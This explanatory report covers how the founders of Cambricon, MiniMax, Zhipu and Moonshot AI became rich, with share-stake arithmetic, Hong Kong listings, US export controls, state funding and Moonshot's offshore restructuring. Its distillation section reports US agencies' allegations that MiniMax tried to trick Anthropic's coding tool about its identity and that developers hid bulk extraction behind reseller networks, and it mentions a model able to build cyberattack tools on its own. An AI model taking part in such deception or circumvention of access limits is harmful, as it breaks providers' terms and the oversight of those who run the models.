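# The founders of Cambricon, MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot AI: their fortunes, state ties, exposure to US restrictions, and views on AGI and safety

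## Who the founders are and how their fortunes arose

Cambricon, MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot AI are Chinese AI companies whose founders became very rich between 2024 and 2026. Cambricon designs chips that run AI systems. The other three develop large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce code. All three have released open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model and modify it.

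The founders are Chen Tianshi (Cambricon); Yan Junjie (MiniMax); Tang Jie, Liu Debing and Zhang Peng (Zhipu); and Yang Zhilin (Moonshot). People disagree about whether US restrictions on Chinese technology made their fortunes or limited them, how far the founders depend on the Chinese state, and whether their statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and safety match what their companies do. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though the founders do not all define it that way. The size of their fortunes is less certain than it appears on rich lists.

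### The founders and their companies

Chen Tianshi, 41, is from Nanchang in Jiangxi province. He and his elder brother, Chen Yunji, both attended the University of Science and Technology of China's class for gifted teenagers. According to 虎嗅网's *41岁，他登顶江西首富* (2026), a profile on a Chinese business site, both became researchers at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They proposed building AI chips there in late 2010, when Nvidia was still a gaming graphics card maker, and their team of twenty had a prototype processor by 2015. In 2016 the founding team and the institute's investment arm set up Cambricon, with Chen Tianshi as chairman and general manager. Huawei used a Cambricon design in a phone chip in 2017.

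Zhipu grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group, a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The company listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology and markets itself abroad as Z.ai. Tang took a doctorate in 2006, built an academic search platform called AMiner and is now chief scientist. Zhang joined the group in 2005 after a master's degree and is chief executive. Liu, who has a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, joined as a senior engineer in 2013 and is now chairman, handling the company's capital. Caixin reports that they founded Zhipu in June 2019 and committed it to large models after OpenAI launched GPT-3 the following year. They were so short of money that they bought used graphics chips from game developers to train GLM-130B, which they unveiled in August 2022. They later focused more on tools that write code and carry out tasks, and less on conversation.

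Yang Zhilin, later Tang's rival, studied in Tang's laboratory. He entered Tsinghua in 2011 and switched to computer science. Tang called him "the best and most talented student" in years, according to Caixin. Yang then completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in four years and co-wrote two influential 2019 papers on language models, Transformer-XL and XLNet. His first company, Recurrent AI, raised nearly $100 million. In early 2023 he and a co-founder, Zhang Yutao, left it to start Moonshot, which released its chatbot Kimi that October. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open-weight model at the time.

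Before founding MiniMax, Yan Junjie was a vice president at the research institute of SenseTime, a Chinese company known for image recognition, and helped build its deep-learning tools. Yan is now MiniMax's chief executive and chief technology officer. *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts* (Zhang, 2026) dates the Shanghai company to December 2021 and its first text model to April 2022. MiniMax sells to consumers more than Zhipu and Moonshot do, through apps such as Talkie and the video generator Hailuo AI. By September 2025 it had reached about 212 million users, of whom about 1.77 million paid.

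### How a share price becomes a fortune

These fortunes consist mainly of shares. For a listed company, estimators multiply the founder's percentage stake by the market capitalisation, which is the share price times the number of shares. An unlisted company has no daily share price, so they use the value of the whole company implied by what investors paid in the latest funding round. If investors pay $1 billion for a tenth of a company, they have valued it at $10 billion, and a founder who holds 30% is worth $3 billion. This is called paper wealth because nobody has offered the founder $3 billion, and anyone who tried to sell the whole stake at once would probably get less.

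Chen's case shows how much the answer can move. At the end of October 2026 Cambricon's market capitalisation was a little over 550 billion yuan, and 虎嗅网 gives Chen's direct stake as 28.32%:

0.2832 × 550 billion ≈ 156 billion yuan

Days earlier, the Hurun Research Institute, which has ranked China's rich since 1999, had estimated Chen's fortune at 205 billion yuan. With Chen's stake at 28.32%, that estimate implies the company was worth about 724 billion yuan.

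Most of the difference comes from the valuation date. Hurun published its list on 27 October but valued everyone as of 1 September, according to its release, carried in 新浪财经's *张一鸣以6700亿元刷新中国首富财富纪录！* (2026). In the same release, Hurun's chairman, Rupert Hoogewerf, puts Cambricon's market capitalisation at close to $100 billion. That is about 667 billion yuan at the exchange rate in Yicai's *ByteDance’s Zhang Regains Crown as China’s Richest Man on Hurun List*, and it would make Chen's direct shares worth roughly 189 billion. So a falling share price accounts for about 33 billion of the 49 billion gap. The other 16 billion or so would have to come from shares Chen holds through other entities, from other assets or from rounding, but the release doesn't break down its total.

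Hurun credits Liu Debing with 39.5 billion yuan, far more than his direct stake in Zhipu can explain. Chang and Li's *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO*, which describes the company's pre-listing filings, gives that stake as 0.2554%. Even at Zhipu's peak valuation, in June 2026, it was worth only a little over 2 billion yuan. Hurun must therefore be counting shares that Liu holds indirectly through some other vehicle, and some of the shares in that vehicle may belong, economically, to other people.

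Hurun checks its information with entrepreneurs, regulators and industry experts, and acknowledges limitations, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). The eight-week delay between valuing fortunes and publishing the list matters especially for AI. AI fortunes in general grew further during those weeks, according to Hurun in 凤凰网's *胡润百富榜* (2026), while Cambricon evidently fell in value.

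Cambricon's shares have a longer trading history, of more than six years, and have swung even more widely. The company listed in Shanghai in July 2020 and was worth more than 100 billion yuan on its first day. By April 2022, with the company still losing money, the shares had dropped more than 80% from their high. They recovered on demand for Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips, and at the end of June 2026 Cambricon became the first company on Shanghai's technology board to pass 1 trillion yuan. Chen's direct stake was then worth about 283 billion yuan. Four months later it was worth 156 billion.

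### The Hong Kong listings

Zhipu and MiniMax began trading in January 2026. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that Zhipu offered 37.42 million new shares at HK$116.20 in its initial public offering (IPO), to raise about HK$4.35 billion at a valuation of HK$51.8 billion. Its shares began trading on 8 January and ended the day 14.4% up. MiniMax followed on 9 January. It sold about 29.2 million shares at HK$165, raising about HK$4.8 billion, and closed its first day at HK$335, according to Yicai's Zhang. Hong Kong investors had applied for 1,837 times the shares on offer to them.

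Very little of either company was for sale. Zhipu offered about 8% of its shares, and nearly 70% of those went to cornerstone investors, who get a guaranteed allocation and usually agree not to sell for six months. If they and the earlier shareholders all kept their shares, only about 2.5% of Zhipu could be traded. The price of that 2.5% set the paper value of the rest, including the founders' shares. Such a thin market exaggerates price moves in both directions.

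Both stocks rose sharply at first. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026) reports that by mid-April Zhipu traded more than 570% above its offer price and MiniMax more than 470%, with double-digit percentage swings within single sessions. On 22 June Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion, about nineteen times its value at listing. *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) links the rise to a new model that ranked second worldwide on a test of web-development tasks, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

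More shares then became available for sale when a six-month ban, known as a lock-up, ended on 8 July, according to The Business Times' *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong* (2026). Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, valued the newly saleable stock at US$11.5 billion. On 9 July, Zhipu sought another HK$31.4 billion from investors, about seven times what its IPO had raised, as Cao (2026) reports in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*. New shares bring in cash for the company but reduce each founder's percentage stake.

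Zhipu's fall in value since June can only be estimated roughly. Its monthly return to the exchange for November, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), lists 487.6 million shares, 46% of which are still unlisted and cannot trade in Hong Kong. It also lists bonds due in 2027 that are convertible into shares at HK$892.50 each. Companies normally set the conversion price above the current market price. If Zhipu did, its shares were trading below HK$892.50 at some point between late June and the end of October, compared with roughly HK$2,200 when the company was valued at HK$1 trillion. At HK$892.50 a share, the whole company would be worth about HK$435 billion.

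The swings have continued. Both stocks fell more than 10% on 15 October. Zhipu fell more than 11% on 25 November, two days after releasing its GLM-5.4 model. It then rose more than 12% the next day and more than 20% the day after that, according to the intraday reports accompanying 证券时报's *港股智谱涨超12%*. 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026) reports that Zhipu was up 20% and MiniMax 48% on the morning of 4 December. A 48% rise, if it lasted, would increase Yan's fortune by about half in a day.

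Estimates of Yan's fortune vary widely. A Forbes article reproduced in QOSHE's *MiniMax Founder’s Net Worth More Than Doubles Amid Rapid Growth* (2026) put it at $7.8 billion on 3 March, when MiniMax was worth HK$258.4 billion ($33 billion). Hurun put it at 22.5 billion yuan (about $3.4 billion) on 1 September. MiniMax may have lost more than half its value between those dates, or Forbes and Hurun may credit Yan with different stakes.

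### Revenues and losses

None of this wealth comes from profits at the model developers. In 2025 Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan ($104.8 million) and lost 4.7 billion yuan, while its research spending rose 45%. MiniMax had revenue of $79 million, more than 70% of it from outside China, and reported a loss of $1.9 billion.

Much of MiniMax's loss came from the same rise in value that made Yan a billionaire. Before its listing, MiniMax had sold investors preferred shares, which accounting rules can treat as a liability. When the company's value rises, so does the liability, and the company records the increase as a loss even though it has paid out no cash. Gordon reports an adjusted loss of $250 million, still about three dollars for each dollar of revenue.

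Investors are paying for growth. Caixin reports that Zhipu's annual recurring revenue from selling access to its models reached 1.7 billion yuan in March 2026, sixty times the level of a year before, and that it raised prices for that access by 83% in the first quarter. Annual recurring revenue projects the current rate of repeat sales over twelve months, so it is well above the money actually received. Zhipu's market value of HK$1 trillion was around 500 times its annual recurring revenue and more than 1,200 times its 2025 revenue. A fortune based on such a valuation depends far more on what investors expect of the 2030s than on the company's results so far.

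### Moonshot's valuation

Moonshot has no share price, and its valuation has jumped with each funding round. A $500 million round in December 2025 valued it at about $4.3 billion. Gordon puts it at $10 billion in January 2026 and $18 billion by April, and in May it was about $20 billion. In July it raised more than $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation, according to unnamed people cited by Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI’s Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion*, and was already seeking another round at about $50 billion, excluding the new money. By September the commonly cited valuation was $50 billion, nearly twelve times what it had been nine months earlier.

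Sales also grew, from a small base. Stanciuc (2026), in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*, reports annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June, so the July round valued Moonshot at well over 100 times sales. Another reason to discount such a valuation when estimating a founder's wealth is that late-round investors often receive rights that ordinary shareholders lack, such as getting their money back first, and the price they pay covers those rights as well as the shares.

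TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) reports that Moonshot applied confidentially at the start of September to list in Hong Kong. The company hopes to raise $3 billion, and the timetable depends on regulators, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). A week later, Ruberry's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026) reported that it was also considering Shanghai. Because the filing is confidential, the prospectus, which would set out who owns the company, is not yet public.

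### Ownership and voting control

The gap between shares owned and votes controlled is widest for Liu Debing. Before Zhipu's listing, he directly owned about 0.25% of the company but controlled about 17.4% of the votes through a shareholding platform, an entity that pools shares and casts their votes together. Tang directly owned 7.41%. Chang and Li report that Liu and Tang, together with Zhang Peng, fellow co-founder Li Juanzi and other allies, controlled 36.96% of the votes in a company with no single controlling shareholder. New share issues have since diluted everyone, so all these percentages are probably lower now.

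Yan and affiliates hold about 26% of MiniMax's votes on what the prospectus calls reserved matters, a short list of decisions such as changes to the company's constitution. Hong Kong lets some founders hold shares with extra votes, but each share counts once on reserved matters, so Yan may have more than 26% of the votes on ordinary business. Yan's economic stake is probably a little below 26%, since Forbes's March figures imply just under 24%.

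Yang's fortune is the least clear. Caixin reports that corporate filings show him with about 51.8% of Moonshot's domestic entity, but this doesn't establish that he has a $26 billion share of the group's $50 billion valuation, because the domestic entity is only one company in the group. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports that Moonshot originally had an overseas holding company, which it has had to unwind. Outside investors in a group with a foreign parent usually hold their shares in the parent, so the Chinese subsidiary's register may not show them. Moonshot has raised more than $5.5 billion from outside investors. Recurrent AI also received a stake, and five of its investors went to arbitration in Hong Kong, alleging that Yang and Zhang Yutao began raising money for Moonshot before obtaining the necessary waivers. Negotiations over that equity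 continue.

Hurun does not seem to have used the 51.8% figure either. At July's $35 billion valuation, it would give Yang about 120 billion yuan. That is more than the fortune of the chip founder Zhu Yiming, whom *AI fuels Chinese tech executives' climb in wealth rankings* (Liu, 2026) puts in 39th place with 109 billion yuan. Hurun's release names Yang as the leading self-made entrepreneur aged 35 or under but gives no figure. Yang's presence on the list implies a fortune of at least 5 billion yuan, the threshold for inclusion.

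The table gives the latest dated estimate for each founder. Stakes in Zhipu are from before its listing.

| Founder | Company | Reported stake or votes | Latest wealth estimate | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Tianshi | Cambricon | 28.32% direct | Nearly 160 billion yuan, direct shares only (late October 2026); 205 billion yuan in total (1 September 2026) | 虎嗅网; Hurun |
| Liu Debing | Zhipu | 0.26% direct; about 17.4% of votes through a platform | 39.5 billion yuan (1 September 2026) | Hurun |
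| Tang Jie | Zhipu | 7.41% direct | 27.5 billion yuan (1 September 2026) | Hurun |
| Zhang Peng | Zhipu | Part of an allied group with 36.96% of votes | — | — |
| Yan Junjie | MiniMax | About 26% of votes on reserved matters, with affiliates | 22.5 billion yuan (1 September 2026) | Hurun |
| Yang Zhilin | Moonshot AI | About 51.8% of the domestic entity; share of the whole group unknown | — | — |

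## Whether US restrictions made or limited these fortunes

US restrictions meant to hold back China's AI industry may have made Chen Tianshi rich. *Sanctions made an AI billionaire out of Chinese prodigy* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) argues that Cambricon gained a vast protected market because Washington cut China off from the most advanced chips and Beijing wanted Chinese replacements. Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chips, could not sell its best products there.

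The opposing view is that the restrictions limit all four companies and that their founders would be even richer without them. Cambricon designs chips but relies on other companies to make them, and it can't use the best factories abroad. Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot need large numbers of advanced chips to train their models. Investors value these three on the expectation that they will keep up with American developers, so a chip shortage that slows their models also threatens their founders' wealth.

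Both views could be right. Protection can raise demand for Cambricon's chips while the loss of foreign factories limits how many it can supply.

### Cambricon's collapse and recovery

Cambricon's first crisis came in 2019, when Huawei abruptly stopped almost all business with it to develop its own chips. Huawei had provided more than 95% of Cambricon's revenue. Cambricon still listed in Shanghai in 2020, but it kept losing money and its shares fell to a low of 46.59 yuan in 2022. That December the US Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, which names organisations that cannot receive US-controlled goods and technology without a licence.

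The listing deterred investors only briefly. In April 2023 Cambricon raised 1.67 billion yuan selling new shares at 121.10 yuan each, 2.6 times the 2022 low, according to its *关于公司2025年度募集资金存放、管理与实际使用情况的专项报告* (2026). But figures in Cambricon's *2025年年度报告* (2026) imply revenue of only about 709 million yuan in 2023, and combined losses of about 1.3 billion yuan in 2023 and 2024.

Cambricon's revenue rose 453% in 2025 to 6.5 billion yuan, and the company made its first annual profit, of 2.06 billion yuan. It sold more shares that year at 1,195.02 yuan each.

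Cambricon's growth has continued in 2026. Third-quarter revenue rose 104% on a year earlier to 3.53 billion yuan, and net profit rose 148% to 1.40 billion. Both were quarterly records, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). Revenue for the first nine months was 9.53 billion yuan, already well above the total for 2025. But Zheng (2026) reports in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* that the shares were 37.1% below their June high on 23 October.

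### How much of the recovery US controls explain

The timing fits the protected-market explanation only loosely. The US began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Cambricon's sales did not rise sharply until more than two years later, partly because Nvidia could still sell weaker chips designed for China, such as the H20.

The company's reported growth rates imply revenue of about 1.1 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024. Washington restricted the H20 only in April 2025, and Beijing warned about the chip's security that summer. Neither can have directly caused this first jump, although customers may have ordered early because they expected restrictions.

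Revenue then stayed between roughly 1.7 billion and 1.9 billion yuan a quarter for the rest of 2025, even as Beijing advised companies to rely less on Nvidia. A shortage of manufacturing capacity would explain that plateau. Smith (2025), in *‘The Nvidia of China’ says revenue spiked 14X last quarter*, cites low yields (too few of the chips produced worked) and analysts who thought a full year's capacity might not satisfy even one large client.

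Better chips explain part of the growth. Cambricon sold about three times as many chips and circuit boards in 2025 as in 2024, and its revenue per unit rose by more than 80%. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell by 1.56 percentage points to 55.15%. The margin should have risen if Cambricon had simply charged captive customers more for the same products. It was probably selling larger or more capable products that cost more to make, though low yields would also raise costs.

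General demand for computing clearly helped. China Securities Journal's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) reports that revenue at Hygon, a larger Chinese chip designer, grew 58% in the first nine months of 2026. MetaX, a smaller one, expected its revenue to at least double. But the US controls do more to explain why the orders went to Chinese companies. According to TrendForce's *China GPU Race Intensifies*, the limits on Nvidia created unprecedented opportunities for domestic chipmakers.

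Cambricon's customer list supports that explanation. Four of its five largest customers in 2025 were new, and they provided about 70% of its revenue. Its overseas sales that year were only 67,082 yuan (roughly $10,000), so it has yet to show that it can win business where customers can buy Nvidia's best chips freely. Low overseas sales don't prove that it would fail there, because a company short of chips has little reason to look for foreign customers.

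Investors' expectations account for much of Chen's fortune. On 23 October 2026 Cambricon was worth 586 billion yuan, about 140 times its profit over the previous twelve months. At 40 times profit, which would still be high for most companies, Chen's direct stake would be worth about 47 billion yuan instead of 166 billion. Cambricon warned in August 2025 that its share price might have moved away from its fundamentals.

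The controls were probably necessary for a fortune this large, because Chinese companies with free access to Nvidia's chips would have had much less reason to try Cambricon's. But Beijing provided some of the protection from Nvidia, and Cambricon also needed a usable product and an AI boom.

This argument applies less well to the model developers. American AI companies do not officially offer their models in China, which protects Zhipu and Moonshot from some competition at home. But MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, where customers can choose American models.

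### What an Entity List entry forbids

Suppliers, American or not, need a licence to provide a company on the Entity List with items covered by US export rules. For Cambricon, the Federal Register notice (2022) applies this requirement to all such items, including software and technology. Officials review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

Cambricon's entry also carries a footnote 4 designation, which extends the restriction to foreign products made with substantial US technology or tools, according to the Commerce Department release *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (BIS, 2022). Advanced chip factories around the world use American equipment, so the rule applies to a factory in Taiwan making a Chinese company's design. It also formally covers transfers within China, but Washington has little means of enforcing it there.

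The entry does not freeze the company's assets or stop Americans from buying its products, using its models or owning its shares.

A committee of US government departments added Cambricon to the Entity List for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items to support China's military modernisation. The notice gives the same explanation for 21 organisations, including Cambricon's subsidiaries and the state institute where the Chen brothers had worked. It describes them as major AI chip organisations that belong to, or have close ties with, government bodies supporting the military, but cites no specific purchase or military project by Cambricon. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

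BIS added Zhipu to the Entity List on 15 January 2025. In *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), BIS said it made ten additions because the entities advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* identifies Zhipu as the first Chinese developer of large language models on the list and reproduces its reply. Zhipu said the decision "lacks factual basis" and would not materially affect its business because it had its own core technology. Its statement describes the company's models and civilian products but does not address the military allegation in any detail.

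The harm to Cambricon was more immediate. In *US adds 36 Chinese entities into Entity List, including YMTC*, Lin expected the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to stop making Cambricon's chips. Lin also expected Cambricon to lose updates to its chip-design software and to find no factory outside China to make its more advanced 7-nanometre design.

Cambricon says in its annual report that the listing puts its supply chain at risk and that changing suppliers could hurt its results. It does not name the factories it uses now. One supplier accounted for 55% of its purchases in 2025, so losing that supplier would be serious.

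Cambricon has also built up its inventories, from 4.9 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than its revenue for those nine months. By then it had paid suppliers another 3 billion yuan in advance. China Securities Journal interprets this as an effort to secure manufacturing capacity. That would make sense for a company worried about supply, but it ties up cash, and the inventory will lose value if customers move on to newer chips.

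The evidence that listing limited Zhipu is weaker. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes Zhipu's newest open-weight model as a serious cybersecurity concern. An American developer reported in September 2026 that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The US standards agency called the model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work released so far. After twenty months on the Entity List, Zhipu was not far behind the frontier in this field. The company might have got there sooner with unrestricted access to chips, but the results do not support a claim that listing stopped it.

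### Why foreign money still reaches the founders

US export rules cover goods and technology, not shares, so Zhipu could list in Hong Kong a year after being added to the Entity List and then seek more money in a second share sale.

Moonshot is relying on Western banks for its Hong Kong listing. *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company might raise up to $5 billion, with Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank among the sponsors and Bank of America as overall coordinator. Constantin argues that Washington restricted hardware but not capital, and that Moonshot still trained its main model on Nvidia chips.

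Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from buying stakes in Chinese companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations or design the most advanced chips. But the rules exempt publicly traded shares. A stock-market listing can therefore let Americans invest in a company they could not have bought into privately. It also gives the founders' shares a market price.

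### The distillation accusations

Model developers can partly make up for their shortage of chips by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale.

The NSA, CISA and FBI followed on 8 September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies named Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and StepFun, but not Cambricon, which makes chips rather than language models.

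The agencies make specific allegations against each company:

- Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2.
- MiniMax drew on Claude and Google's Gemini in late 2025 to improve the reasoning and coding of its M2 model. It also tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing it was a MiniMax product.
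- Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. It also drew on Claude.

The agencies say Chinese developers hid this activity behind networks of resellers, broke the American companies' terms of use and probably acted with their government's knowledge. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and say it saves time and money.

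China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, quotes a spokesperson who called them groundless. The ministry said developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. This defence of distillation doesn't answer the more serious allegation that companies used disguised accounts to get around restrictions.

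It is uncertain how much the founders' companies gained from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the US disclosures do not measure distillation's role across Chinese AI. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the fortunes at Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot depend heavily on access to American models, which American companies are now trying to cut off.

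### Overseas data centres and other restrictions

Chinese developers have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries. Limits on exports to China did not stop this because the chips never enter China. Since 19 November, the US has required a licence for advanced AI chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

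If Moonshot loses this access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the most direct evidence that chip restrictions could limit Yang Zhilin's fortune, since rivals would have much longer to overtake each Kimi model. But the forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which has not happened, and Moonshot has an interest in making the rule look harmful.

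The same rule could benefit Chen if Cambricon can get enough chips made, because a developer that can't rent Nvidia chips abroad has more reason to buy Chinese ones.

Some of the measures are already binding, while others are only accusations or proposals. For example, the House committees recommend penalizing companies that extract capabilities from American models, but this recommendation has no legal force.

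| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Companies most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China | In force since October 2022, with later changes | Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot as users of chips; Cambricon as a competitor of Nvidia |
| Entity List entries | In force since December 2022 for Cambricon and January 2025 for Zhipu | Cambricon and Zhipu |
| Treasury limits on US investment | In force since January 2025; exception for publicly traded shares | Unlisted developers of very large models |
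| Licences for chips in overseas data centres | In force since 19 November 2026 | Developers that rent computing abroad |
| US advisory on distillation | Accusations and advice to American companies; no penalties | Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu |
| House committees' proposals | Recommendations | Chinese model developers |

### Evidence that would decide between the two positions

If both governments let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips freely, that would be the clearest test of whether protection made Chen rich. Cambricon's products would deserve more of the credit if its new customers stayed, but the case that protection explains his fortune would be much stronger if they left. Substantial sales outside China would also count against protection as the explanation.

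Whether Cambricon meets its revenue target will help show how far the loss of foreign factories limits it. The company wants at least 100 billion yuan of revenue in total from 2026 through 2028. If its fourth quarter of 2026 matches the third, it will need about 43 billion yuan a year in 2027 and 2028, more than three times its 2026 revenue. A shortfall would point to a manufacturing limit if customers were still waiting for chips, but to weak demand if Cambricon had large unsold stocks.

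For the model developers, the most important evidence will be the dates and quality of their next releases. If Moonshot's releases slow after it loses overseas computing, while American developers keep their pace, the restrictions will have limited what it can build. A steady pace would suggest that it has found enough chips elsewhere or learned to manage with fewer. The effect of distillation is harder to isolate, because American companies are tightening access to their models while Washington tightens access to chips. Separating the two effects would require records of how much computing and American model output went into each release, and only the developers have complete ones.

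## How far the founders depend on the Chinese state, and whether they influence it

Some see the four companies as national champions whose founders stay rich for as long as the government is content with them. In this view, public institutions trained the founders and helped fund the companies, Beijing steers buyers towards them, and regulators decide whether they can go public.

Others see the companies as private businesses led by researchers. Venture capital firms and large internet companies funded much of their growth, MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, and Chinese cities compete to invest in them. In this view, the state courts the founders because it needs what they build.

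How far the founders depend on the Chinese state or influence it varies by company, and also by whether one considers who funded the company, who buys from it, who can block its decisions, or who listens to its founder. The companies differ widely in their funding and customers, but much less in the state's power to block their decisions. Even Moonshot's private funding did not protect it when regulators objected to its structure.

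### Public money

Cambricon has the deepest state roots of the four companies. It began at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Just before Cambricon listed in 2020, the institute's investment arm held about 18% of the company and Chen Tianshi held 33%. New share issues have since diluted both stakes. The academy therefore gained from the rise in the share price that made Chen rich, but its stake was too small to outvote him.

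Zhipu began at a public university and later took money from several local governments. In March 2025, two months after the US government put Zhipu on the Entity List, investment companies owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu together committed about 1.8 billion yuan. State-owned funds in Shanghai added 1 billion yuan in July. In June 2025, OpenAI put Zhipu's total state-backed investment at more than $1.4 billion, but OpenAI is a competitor with an interest in emphasizing Zhipu's state ties.

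US policy probably increased Zhipu's need for this money. MiniMax and Zhipu both relied largely on venture capital, according to The Information, and Washington's limits on American investment reduced the amount available to them. Each city also wanted a stake in a prominent AI company, so the cities seem to have courted Zhipu more than they directed it. Zhipu needs them less now that it is listed. The share sale it launched in July 2026 sought about ten times what those four local governments had put in.

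Moonshot began with private backers, including Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firms IDG and HSG. The state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile joined in May 2026, in a round of more than $2 billion that also included the delivery company Meituan and the private equity firm CPE, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). The size of China Mobile's stake isn't public, but it must have bought less than a tenth of Moonshot in that round, since all the investors together bought about a tenth at a $20 billion valuation.

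In August, Moonshot was bringing in several more state-backed institutions in the hope of winning regulators' approval for its listing, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 杨 (2026) in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构*. If the report is right, Moonshot wanted these investors for more than their money, and its state ties resulted from its success and its need for approval and do not explain how the company got started.

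### Customers

Local governments kept Cambricon going after Huawei left. In 2019 about two-thirds of its revenue came from computing clusters (large sets of linked machines) built for public bodies in Zhuhai and Xi'an. Its revenue was much larger in 2023, and most of it still came from clusters.

Cambricon's more recent boom has come mostly from new customers. The company does not name them, so it's unclear how many are state-owned. Even private customers would not make the company independent of the state, since an internet company that orders Cambricon's chips may be acting on Beijing's advice about Nvidia as well as on its own needs.

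Zhipu has also sold mainly in China. In the first half of 2025, about 85% of its revenue came from models installed on customers' own machines, an arrangement that suits government bodies and state-owned companies with sensitive data. Many private companies want this too, so 85% is only an upper limit on the share of revenue that came from public-sector sales of this kind.

Zhipu's business is changing quickly, though, as it sells more online access to its models. Monthly payments from developers give Zhipu income that no ministry or city directly controls.

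MiniMax is the clearest exception to the view that these companies are national champions. More than 70% of its revenue comes from foreign customers, whom the Chinese state did not supply and could not easily replace if they left. The state could still affect these sales by limiting what Chinese AI companies may offer abroad.

### How Moonshot lost its Cayman company

Moonshot is an example of how much power the state has over a company it did not create. Until 2026 the group's parent was a Cayman Islands company in which foreign investors could buy shares. The parent controlled the mainland business through contracts instead of owning it, an arrangement that made the mainland business a variable interest entity (VIE).

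China restricts foreign ownership in sectors such as internet services and telecoms, and VIE contracts give a foreign company control without formal ownership. Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026) reports that Moonshot raised $2.2 billion offshore from investors including Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and the social media company Xiaohongshu.

In the same April article, Caixin puts Yang's stake in the mainland company at 78.968%, far above the 51.8% it reports elsewhere. The difference would make sense if the lower figure dates from after some investors had moved onto the mainland register.

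China never formally banned these offshore holding structures, and its 2023 rules on overseas listings kept them legal. But in March 2026 the China Securities Regulatory Commission confirmed that it had asked some companies to unwind theirs before going further. It cited unclear ownership and regulatory risk, according to *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Withers. The regulator reportedly cleared only one company with such a structure for a Hong Kong listing in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 in a similar period of 2025.

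MiniMax listed in January with its Cayman structure intact. Moonshot was a few months behind, and by then that route was nearly closed. Listing in Hong Kong did not exempt Moonshot from the regulator's oversight either, because Chinese officials treat Hong Kong listings as overseas listings (Fortune, 2026).

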